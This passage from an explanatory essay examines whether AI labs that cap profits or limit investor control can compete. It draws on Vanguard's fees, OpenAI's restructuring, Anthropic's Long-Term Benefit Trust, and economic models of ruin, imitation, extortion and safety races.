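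The fund manager Vanguard is a much better example of a company that limits profit and wins. Its funds own the company and its customers own the funds, so no outside shareholders take a profit, as Vanguard's *Value of ownership* (2026) explains. When the company earns more than it needs, it can cut its fees.

According to Vanguard's *Historical average U.S. expense ratios*, its average annual fee fell from 0.68% of customers' money in 1975 to 0.06% in 2025, while the industry average fell from 0.73% to 0.39%. If $100,000 grows at 6% a year before fees, a customer paying Vanguard's 2025 average would have about $50,000 more after 30 years than one paying the industry's.

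In June 2026, Vanguard overtook BlackRock as the largest American provider of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like shares. It managed $4.39 trillion in ETFs to BlackRock's $4.36 trillion, according to Financial Planning's *Vanguard ends BlackRock's 20-year run atop U.S. ETF market* (2026). BlackRock's average fee was 0.16%, four times Vanguard's 0.04%. At those rates, BlackRock would collect about $7 billion a year from its ETFs and Vanguard less than $2 billion.

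Vanguard leads in revenue if mutual funds are included. Of the 11 asset managers that collected the most in fees in 2024, it had the lowest average fee but the largest share of the industry's fee revenue, 13%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Low-Cost Vanguard Generates the Most Fee Revenue* (2025).

Trust probably explains some of this success. Investors can see a fund's current fee but not what it will charge in 20 years, and selling their shares may mean paying tax. A manager with outside shareholders could attract customers with a low fee and raise it later. If Vanguard did this, the extra money would belong to the customers who paid it.

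But other companies have reached similarly low fees without Vanguard's structure. *2026 US Fund Fee Study* (Evens and McCann, 2026) calculates that Vanguard and Charles Schwab, which has ordinary shareholders, tied for the lowest average fee in 2025, at 0.07%. Fidelity introduced index funds with no fee at all in 2018. Schwab and Fidelity can earn money from customers in other ways, much as some AI companies subsidise cheap models with income from their other businesses.

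Vanguard says its presence often encourages competitors to cut fees. That is plausible, since the cheapest fifth of funds took in $694 billion in 2025 while the rest lost $244 billion. Evens and McCann also credit a change in how financial advisers earn money. More of them now charge clients directly instead of taking a commission from the fund, so they have less reason to recommend expensive funds.

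Unlike an AI company, Vanguard could also take on more customers without first paying for anything like data centres. Its fees were barely below average in 1975, and it could lower them gradually as it grew. It could therefore grow without outside shareholders.

### Staff who accept less

A profit limit may make it cheaper to hire people who care about a company's mission. Suppose a researcher could earn $100 elsewhere but would accept $80 to work on something worthwhile. The researcher is in effect donating $20, and has less reason to do so if an owner can keep it. Glaeser and Shleifer similarly argue that non-profit status protects donors and volunteers from an owner who would profit from their generosity.

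Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) is the standard model of workers who care about an organisation's mission. These workers need smaller bonuses to work hard, and competition between employers tends to match them with organisations whose mission they share. This matching makes both sides more productive than they would be if everyone had to be motivated by money.

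In the raffle model, cheaper effort can make up for a smaller stake, but only if the saving applies to most of the company's spending. If a profit limit cuts a company's stake from 100 to 80 while its rival's stays at 100, the company's chance of winning falls from 50% to 44.4%. If all its effort became 20% cheaper, its chance would return to 50%. But if salaries were only a quarter of its spending and chips most of the rest, cutting salaries by 20% would lower its total costs by 5% and raise its chance only to 45.7%. The company's mission matters more if it attracts a few exceptional researchers whom the company could not otherwise hire.

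Some scientists accept lower pay for work they prefer. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern compared the job offers each biologist received, so that differences in talent wouldn't distort the results. Employers that let their scientists publish research offered roughly a quarter less. But scientists may want to publish to advance their careers or out of curiosity, so this doesn't show that they would accept less for a social mission.

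A field experiment came closer to testing that. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry company and varied its job advertisements. Describing the work as socially oriented brought in 25% more applicants, about the same effect as raising pay by 36%, and the people it attracted were more productive. Data entry is very different from AI research, though, and the workers weren't choosing a career.

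High pay doesn't necessarily deter dedicated people either. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi studied a Mexican government programme that advertised jobs at two salaries. The higher salary attracted applicants who were more able and no less motivated by public service. An uncapped company may therefore be able to offer both high pay and a convincing mission.

### Hiring at the AI labs

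OpenAI's founders used its non-profit status to recruit. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), the legal scholar Rose Chan Loui repeats a story that co-founder Greg Brockman offered ten AI researchers jobs at much less than Google or Microsoft would have paid. In the story, nine accepted because they worried about how AI would develop. OpenAI still paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filings.

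Later evidence on retention favours Anthropic. In a 2025 report on technology workers, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Some of those who moved, such as the safety researcher Jan Leike, had publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

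But Anthropic doesn't cap its investors' profits, so its record is weak evidence of whether a profit limit helps. At most, it suggests that a mission can help without a profit limit. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, which gave staff a financial reason to stay. And the people who join a smaller company may differ from those who join Meta or Google.

In the summer of 2025, Meta tested the loyalty of its competitors' researchers by trying to hire them. Altman said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers had left for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that many of his staff had turned Meta down and that he wouldn't raise individual salaries to match its offers.

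Both men had an interest in making their companies sound attractive. People who turned Meta down also did not necessarily put mission above money. Staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up without a profit cap, turned down very large offers that summer too. They may have expected their shares to be worth more, or wanted to keep working with the same people.

Staff who join for a mission can also leave over it. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls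 and that it slowed down when necessary.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then urged others to follow, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many did, the labs would have to pay more for replacements or change their behaviour to keep their remaining staff. But the replacements might care less about safety, leaving fewer people inside to argue for caution. The effect on competition also depends on where people go. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and started a company that became one of its strongest competitors.

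Two prominent resignations don't show that either company is having trouble hiring. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. People can share Coxon's fears and still think they do more good inside a lab.

### What a cap costs in capital

A cap on returns can stop investors from funding a company even if they think it has a reasonable chance of success. Let p be the chance of success, and suppose the investment becomes worthless otherwise. If the cap is m times the investment and investors need an expected return of R times their money, they will invest only if

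pm ≥ R

If returns are capped at 100 times the investment and investors require an expected return of 10 times, the company needs at least a 10% chance of success. At 5%, investors can expect at most five times their money.

An ordinary start-up with poor odds can offer investors a larger share of the company. A larger share doesn't help once the cap is binding. An investor who put in $1 billion for the entire company could still collect no more than $100 billion. A 5% chance of collecting that is worth $5 billion, half of what the investor needs.

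A more established company can attract money with a lower cap because it is more likely to succeed and investors don't need such a high return. If the chance of success is 50% and investors want an expected return of three times their money, a cap of six times is enough. However, the return they want depends on what else they could buy. If an uncapped rival offers an expected return of five times their money, the capped company needs a cap of ten times. A cap that worked when a company had few competitors may fail once investors can choose among several similar labs.

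### How OpenAI lost its cap

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that depended on donations, and received about $130 million in its early years. By 2019, its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a subsidiary that could take investment and give employees a financial stake. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

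The non-profit also kept control of the subsidiary. According to Chicago Booth Review, investors and employees with equity had to accept terms that put the mission first. These terms limited both what investors could demand and how much they could earn.

The cap became looser before it disappeared. In 2023, The Economist reported a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. A cap of 100 in 2025 would have reached about 250 in 2030 and 620 in 2035.

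Meanwhile, OpenAI had little trouble raising money under its profit cap, and by early 2025 investors valued it at $300 billion. But they increasingly invested on the condition that its structure would change. Those in its last two funding rounds had reportedly won the right to reclaim or withhold $26.6 billion if the company didn't remove the non-profit's control by certain deadlines.

Altman said in May 2025 that OpenAI's profit cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. He said OpenAI would instead adopt "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

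This explanation is puzzling at first, because investors should hardly care about a cap that applies only to enormous profits if competition makes such profits unlikely. Chan Loui inferred from their objections to the cap that they expect to make far more than a trillion dollars. Luigi Zingales, the economist interviewing her, was more suspicious of their wish for control. He argued that the non-profit's control constrains investors only when something would be very profitable but bad for humanity.

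Investors can still object to a cap that they don't expect to reach. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of returning 200 times the investment, a 15% chance of returning ten times, and otherwise returns nothing. The expected return is 11.5 times the investment. A cap of 100 times would apply in only one case in 20, but it would reduce the expected return to 6.5 times, a loss of more than 40%. So even if Altman was right that huge profits had become less likely, investors could still have had good reason to want the cap removed.

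Investors may also have had an ordinary reason to want control. In November 2023, the non-profit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days under a new board. An investor might fear another such crisis without wanting the company to do anything harmful.

The crisis also complicates the argument that mission-minded staff help a company keep its limits. The non-profit could do little with its legal power when nearly everyone who could carry out its mission was ready to quit. By then, many employees had equity in the subsidiary and stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed. Some may also have sided with Altman because they trusted him or thought the board had acted badly.

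OpenAI first planned to end the non-profit's control, but kept it after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

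The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. At first, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's independence depended on whether they acted differently in their two roles.

The foundation gave up its claim on extreme profits in return for a share of all profits. For example, if investors had put in $10 billion, all of it capped at a return of 100 times, the first $1 trillion of value would have belonged to them.

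| Value of the company | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The real caps differed between funding rounds, and the warrant would add to the last figure. Still, the new arrangement pays the foundation more if OpenAI is very successful, but much less if it earns the enormous profits that the cap was meant to redirect.

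### Anthropic's limit on control

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. It is a public benefit corporation, which permits its directors to consider the public but does not firmly oblige them to put it first. For that reason, Chan Loui dismissed the status as "good PR" when OpenAI proposed adopting it. Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees gradually gain the right to choose a majority of its directors.

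The trustees own no shares, which follows the same logic as a non-profit board. Glaeser and Shleifer note that non-profits often choose board members who can't benefit personally from the surplus and so have less reason to put money before quality. The Trust changes who can overrule Anthropic's investors and employees, but they still gain from every extra dollar of profit, so their stake in competing is no smaller.

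This arrangement has not kept investors away. Anthropic has far more money than anyone could expect to raise from donors. OpenAI's investors had earlier set conditions that called for removing the foundation's control, but they also accepted it in the end, while the cap on their returns disappeared. They may have minded the cap more, or the attorneys general may have left them no choice about control.

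The Trust can influence safety only if the directors it chooses are willing to refuse something profitable. In February 2026, it didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Investors may have accepted the Trust because they expected it to cost them little, or because they knew they could change it if it cost them more.

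## Which companies survive a long contest

A profit limit can leave a company with money that its owners would otherwise have taken out. In a long contest, that money may decide which companies survive. Yet many economists have believed that competition gradually removes every company that doesn't maximise its profit.

### The claim that markets select profit maximisers

Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this claim in 1953. He argued that managers might decide by habit or even at random, but a company prospers and expands if their decisions happen to match those of a profit maximiser. Otherwise it loses money and can continue only with outside help. Eventually, most surviving companies will behave as if they were maximising profit.

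Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that a company needs positive profits to survive, though these may be far below the maximum. It earns them by doing better than its competitors, so a fairly slow company can win if its competitors are all slower.

Alchian also warned against mistaking luck for skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by chance alone. Vanguard's survival through fifty years of low fees is likewise hard to interpret without knowing how many similar companies failed.

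### How paying out profits leads to ruin

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested Friedman's claim in a model where earnings are uncertain and a company fails when its money runs out. They defined profit as the payments owners receive, with later payments counting for less. A company that maximises this profit is certain to fail eventually, while one that keeps more of its earnings may survive forever.

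Suppose a company has a cash reserve x, which grows by μ a year on average, and σ measures how much its earnings vary from year to year. To lose a reserve of 8, the company must first lose 4 and then lose another 4. The chance of losing 8 is therefore the chance of losing 4 multiplied by itself. A chance that shrinks in this way is an exponential function of the reserve, and the full calculation gives

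chance of ruin = exp(−2μx/σ²)

With μ = 1, σ = 2 and a starting reserve of x = 4, a company that keeps everything it earns has a 13.5% chance of ever being ruined. Doubling the starting reserve to 8 lowers the chance to 1.8%. Most of the danger comes early, before the reserve has had time to grow.

If the company pays its owners a fixed amount each year, the reserve grows more slowly, and μ in the formula falls by the amount of the payment. Starting from a reserve of 4, the results are:

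| Paid out each year | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.75 | 61% |
| 1 | 100% |

A company that maximises payouts pays nothing while its reserve is below a certain level and pays out everything above that level. Each extra dollar of reserve provides a little less protection than the one before, and at some point owners would rather have the dollar. But because the reserve can never grow past that level, sooner or later a long enough run of losses will wipe it out.

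How soon depends on how impatient the owners are. Solving the model with the same μ and σ gives the level at which the company starts paying out and how long it lasts on average from there:

| Owners' discount rate | Reserve at which payouts start | Average time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4 | 121 years |
| 10% | 5.7 | 28 years |
| 20% | 3.6 | 6 years |

Even when a company's ruin is certain, it may be too far off to matter if the owners are patient. But it could come within one technology boom if they want their money quickly, as many investors in risky companies do.

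But safety costs the owners a lot. At a discount rate of 10% and a starting reserve of 4, the best payout plan is worth 8.2 to them. Paying out a steady 0.5 a year is worth only 3.9, although it gives the company a 63% chance of lasting forever.

### Who would invest in a company that pays less

Dutta and Radner argue that even when investors can choose between companies, a company can raise money while paying them less than it could, because they only need the return they could get elsewhere. If investors want $10 from a project that could pay $15, the founder can decide what happens to the other $5. In one of Dutta and Radner's examples, the founder gives investors the market return and leaves the founder's own share in the company as a reserve. If every generation of new companies includes some like this, companies that maximise payouts eventually make up a negligible fraction of the survivors.

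A company can take less profit and still survive if its business is better than its rivals', because it then has something to spare. If anyone could instantly copy the most productive business, competition for capital would force every founder to maximise payouts to investors. A frontier lab with a clear lead therefore has more room for restraint than one of several similar labs.

A company that runs out of money can sometimes raise more. Dutta and Radner accept that a payout maximiser could survive this way, but only by returning to investors repeatedly. If each rescue costs more than the last, the company's owners will eventually prefer to close it. A company that keeps a large reserve instead may attract a takeover. Control rights like those of the OpenAI Foundation could help such a company keep its money by making a hostile takeover harder.

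The model leaves out competition for customers. Dutta and Radner's preliminary work suggested that profit maximisers facing such competition could either survive or fail. In *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) found that selection does favour profit-maximising firms, but the resulting market doesn't behave as standard theory predicts.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "profit". A company that maximised its total earnings, instead of what its owners received, would never pay out anything, because every payout brings failure closer. When investment choices are fixed, this is also the policy that gives a company the best chance of surviving. Dutta and Radner's result is therefore an argument against taking money out of a company, but it gives no reason to earn less.

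Price restraint may even make ruin more likely. If a company gives up 0.5 a year by lowering its prices and gains no extra business, its chance of ruin rises from 13.5% to 37%, the same as if it had paid that money to shareholders. A profit limit helps only if the company keeps the money it withholds from investors.

Leaving profits in a company helps it survive whatever the owners' motives, and whether or not anyone would want it to win. A foundation that takes dividends to pay for malaria nets reduces the company's reserves as much as shareholders who take the same amount to buy yachts. A founder who takes nothing out because he wants to crush every competitor builds the largest reserve.

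### Hurting yourself to hurt a rival more

A company can also improve its chances of survival by weakening its competitors. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power may outlast profit maximisers by behaving spitefully, that is, by giving up some of its own profit to reduce theirs by more.

Take the earlier market in which the margin is 12 minus total output, and two companies make 4 units each:

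| Units made by companies 1 and 2 | Margin | Profits of companies 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 and 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 and 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Making a fifth unit lowers company 1's profit by 1 and its rival's by 4. If each has yearly fixed costs of 13, company 1 still makes money but company 2 does not. Company 2 could cut its output to 3.5 units, its best reply, but it would earn only 12.25 before fixed costs and still lose money. Low margins can therefore help a company win even when its rival doesn't retreat immediately, provided the company can survive them longer than its rival can.

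When companies copy whoever earned the most, low margins spread. In the table, the bigger producer always earns more than the smaller one as long as the margin is positive, so the smaller one copies it. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) showed that if companies copy success and occasionally experiment, in the long run they all make so much that the price falls to the cost of another unit. A company that then cut back from 6 units to 5 would earn 5 instead of nothing, but its rival would earn 6, so nobody would copy the cut.

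Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that even a tiny difference in costs breaks the theory's prediction, because companies then spend some of their time at every outcome where they all choose the same output. But in their experiments, output still ended up close to the prediction.

### What people do in experimental markets

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, told some participants what each rival had done and earned, and others only the rivals' average output or price. Markets were more competitive when participants could see who was earning the most.

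The same three economists ran another experiment with four sellers in each market. Total output would have been about 79 units if each seller had maximised profit given what the others produced, and 99 if the price had fallen to cost. Participants who knew the demand, the costs and their rivals' total output produced about 84 units. Those who could also see each rival's output and profit produced 91. Participants who saw their rivals' results but didn't know the demand or costs could do little except imitate them, and they produced 96 in the last 20 rounds, close to the 99 at which profits disappear.

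A few participants came closer to committing to high output. One periodically raised her output to 100 and made almost a monopolist's profit once the others had cut theirs. In another group, one seller produced the maximum or nearly the maximum in 18 of the last 20 rounds, and two of the three rivals stopped producing. These are only two cases, but they suggest that rivals will sometimes cut back when an opponent floods the market.

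The fall in margins may also be temporary. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2012) ran markets for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, whereas earlier studies had stopped at around 50 rounds. Prices again fell nearly to cost within 50 rounds, but after about 100, sellers started cutting their output, and pairs eventually came close to the highest profit they could make together. Sellers had switched from copying the best earner to matching each other's output and moving in whichever direction had last raised their own profit. If one seller expanded, the other soon did too, so expanding no longer raised profits.

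Groups of three sellers often colluded partially. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found that even 1,200 rounds were apparently not enough for four sellers to collude.

A market with two or three frontier labs might therefore return to high margins after a price war, while one with many open-weight competitors probably would not. But if labs reconsidered their prices once a month, 100 rounds would take more than eight years, and some labs might run out of money before then.

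### Extortion and generosity

Companies also deal with one another as partners, and a company that gains more than each of its partners may still do badly overall. The standard model of such dealings is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies decide each month whether to tell each other about security flaws they have found. If both share, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. A company gains more in any single month by withholding, but both do better if they keep sharing than if they keep withholding.

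In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for this game that guarantee one player a larger share of the gains. In one of their examples, the extortioner decides by chance, using probabilities that depend on the previous month:

| What happened last month | Chance that the extortioner shares |
|---|---|
| Both shared | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner shared | 1/2 |
| Only the partner shared | 7/26 |
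| Neither shared | 0 |

Over a long period, the extortioner's gain above 1 is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does. The partner does best by sharing every month. The extortioner then shares in 7 months out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. A partner who never shared would get only 1.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied the opposite kind of strategy in 2013. A generous player always shares after a month in which both players shared, and sometimes shares after a month in which its partner didn't. If the two don't always share, the generous player's average payoff falls further below 3 than its partner's does. For example, its shortfall is twice its partner's if it shares 30% of the time after only it shared, 80% after only its partner shared, and 20% after neither did.

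When these two strategies meet themselves and each other, their average gains are:

| Pair | Average gains |
|---|---|
| Two generous companies | 3 and 3 |
| An extortioner and a generous company | 2.2 and 1.4 |
| Two extortioners | 1 and 1 |

An extortioner earns more than a generous company when the two deal with each other, but generosity can still spread. If 20 companies all deal with one another and half are generous, the generous ones average 2.16 and the extortioners 1.63, because extortioners get little from each other. If companies copy whatever has earned the most, more of them will become generous. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies do well in all but the smallest evolving populations.

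That exception matters for AI, where only a few companies are at the frontier. With these numbers, a lone generous company does better than the extortioners around it only if there are at least five companies. With two, the extortioner wins. The companies must also deal with each other repeatedly and notice what the other did last time. A company couldn't respond if its partner secretly broke an agreement.

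In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play repeatedly against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous. The extortionate programs outscored all their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs. People who felt exploited refused to cooperate fully, even though this cost them money.

A later experiment by Zhijian Wang and colleagues, published in 2016, found the reverse. Extortion earned more than generosity when participants played for longer and knew they were facing a computer. People may punish unfairness less when their opponent isn't a person. A company's board might also accept a bad deal if it is better than no deal, although its managers could resent the other side as much as anyone. A lab that sells to thousands of developers also earns less from harsh terms if the developers can leave for a rival.

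### Competitors that want only to grow

In these models, generosity spreads when generous companies earn more and other companies copy them. But a competitor that values growth for its own sake may not care about the gains from cooperation.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that people with good aims are at no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain money and power. They differ from their rivals only in how they use what they gain. For example, a charitable company could compete as hard as a greedy one and give the money away at the end.

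In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this may fail against competitors with what he calls "locust-like" values, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race to settle other galaxies, for example, a locust-like competitor would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, while someone who wanted to use the galaxy wouldn't.

A similar problem could arise between companies. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, and the other spends part of its income on good causes and grows by 15%. After 30 years, the second makes up only 22% of their combined size. It could avoid this by postponing its spending, as the strategy-stealing assumption suggests. But some spending can't be postponed. For example, a company that wants its current products to be safe has to pay for testing now.

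Carlsmith separates this problem from an ordinary wasteful race. If two competitors want to use their resources, both would gain from agreeing to waste less on fighting. But a competitor that wants only growth gives up what it values by slowing down, so there may be nothing to offer it. Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages, including rules against lying and cheating, a duty to protect vulnerable people, and time spent thinking about whether a strategy is right.

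His main remedy is to prevent such competitors from arising or becoming too powerful. This also frightens him, because whoever had that much control could become a tyrant or stop useful experiments.

Carlsmith acknowledges that he can choose the most threatening of all possible opponents, one that real competition may never produce. Good aims might also have advantages of their own. An audience member suggested that markets reward companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to their money, which may not match what is good. He was talking about the very distant future, so his argument is a weak guide to which AI company will be ahead in ten years.

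In the short run, a company devoted to growth also has to avoid ruin. Suppose each year's expansion has a 60% chance of tripling the money put into it and a 40% chance of losing it all. A company that always invests everything grows by 80% a year on average, but has only an 8% chance of surviving five years. If it instead invests half its money each year and holds the rest in reserve, it doubles in a good year and halves in a bad one, so it grows by about 15% in a typical year and never loses everything. The 80% average comes from a few enormous successes, so if many companies in a market invest everything, one of them may still end up the largest.

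### The labs' reserves and commitments

Frontier labs pay their investors little or nothing, but this doesn't protect them the way retaining earnings protects firms in Dutta and Radner's model. Those firms can use their retained earnings to cover losses. A lab that spends its money on chips and data centres may have grown without having much cash to fall back on.

OpenAI planned from the start of its expansion to depend on outside money for years. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that the company showed investors forecasts of an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, followed by meaningful profits by 2030. Cumulative cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, would reach $115 billion through 2029. OpenAI had also signed computing deals worth up to $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of up to $175 billion a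 year, when it expected sales of $13 billion in 2025.

Anthropic's plan was more cautious than OpenAI's. It expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027, while OpenAI expected 57% in both years. Smith also reported that Anthropic was avoiding image and video generation, which needs far more computing power. This choice is a form of scope restraint, although Anthropic may have avoided those businesses because it thought they were unprofitable.

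By late 2026 the gap between the two companies' finances had widened. Anthropic, which had expected to burn cash in 2026, took in more than it spent in the first half of the year, while OpenAI was still making large losses. OpenAI had $600 billion of data-centre commitments, well below the earlier total, though the two figures may not cover the same contracts. OpenAI would need 15 years to bring in $600 billion at its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate.

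If a company loses money on average, μ is negative and the ruin formula no longer applies. The company is certain to run out of money unless it gets new funding or changes its business. Anthropic's reserve of about $131 billion would cover losses the size of OpenAI's for about three years. This estimate is rough because it uses operating losses rather than cash burn. Operating losses include costs such as shares given to staff and leave out some spending on equipment.

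OpenAI's finance chief said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. If so, much of its loss is a choice, and it could cut spending before its money ran out. Commitments to buy computing power make this harder, because a lab must keep paying when demand falls unless it can delay or cancel the contracts. Altman thought having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely danger than having too much. He may be right about the race for customers, but a company that buys too much still has to pay for it, even if it is ahead.

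OpenAI can also keep raising money, as it has done so far. But it may need more just when investors have lost confidence in AI and its rivals may also be looking for money. Google and Meta could then draw on profits from their other businesses, so they may outlast labs that depend mostly on AI.

DeepSeek's low prices don't protect it much either. Its 2026 funding round of about $7 billion would cover roughly seven years of the costs Liang estimated, even without any sales, but he hopes to spend the money on chips long before then.

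## Slowing down when the danger is shared

Money in reserve protects a company against its own losses, but not against a catastrophe that a rival causes. If one AI company lost control of a dangerous system, its competitors could lose everything too. The raffle model leaves out this shared risk. When the race itself is dangerous, a company that slows down makes it more likely that there will be a prize to win. Whether that is worth falling behind depends on how rivals respond and how large the danger is.

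### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, which many later models start from. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

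The teams also differ in enmity, which measures how much they mind losing to each other. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the team behind would drop every precaution to win. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is then 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its safety below 0.3, and a win that risky is worth less to it than letting the leader win. In general, the leader's safety level can be as high as its lead divided by the enmity, so a large enough lead allows full caution.

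More teams can make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two of ten teams are likely to be closer in skill than two teams picked at random. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's skill. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that this holds mainly when the slightest advantage guarantees victory. If luck matters too, knowing the others' skill often makes the race safer. Teams that learn they are far apart in skill compete less, although teams that learn they are close still cut corners.

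### What a month of delay is worth

The race in that early model happens in a single step. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models one that lasts months or years. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. It devotes another 5% to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Its computing power doubles every six months whatever it chooses.

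A slower lab has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger. The monthly dangers add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of a catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

At full speed, H is 1.39 and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three labs took one month longer, H would fall by about 0.083 and the chance would drop to about 73%. Gan calls this reduction in H the value of a month.

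A lab that delays on its own gets only a third of this reduction, because the other two labs still cause their share of the danger. It also waits longer for its payoff, which Gan counts as a loss of 0.25% a month, and becomes less likely to win the prize.

Suppose three labs have equal chances of winning a prize worth 3, and each has a business worth 1 whether or not it wins. Each lab's expected payoff is then 2. In Gan's calibration, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7%, which reduces its expected payoff to about 1.95, a loss of 2.5%.

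The delay therefore costs the lab about 2.75% in total. Since the lab gets only a third of the reduction in danger, it will accept the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times that cost, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle. For N labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In the example, π is one half, because the prize is worth 3 and the three businesses together are worth 3. With κ at 0.075, the contest for the prize contributes 7.5 of the 8.3 points, and Nr contributes the remaining 0.75.

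If a common rule slowed all three labs together, no lab's odds would change and the labs would get the full reduction in danger. They would then accept a month's delay whenever its value was at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower than the one they face when racing.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

These hurdles lead to very different races:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
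|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A lottery awards the prize, regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| The labs follow the common rule that suits them best | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| They follow a common rule, but may delay by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Capability work would continue even at a share of 0.06%. After 69 months of doubling, computing power would have grown about 2,900-fold, so that share would be more than three times what a racing lab uses for capability at the start.

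Making the labs use more of their computing power for safety would help less than slowing them down. If each lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they devote to capability from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

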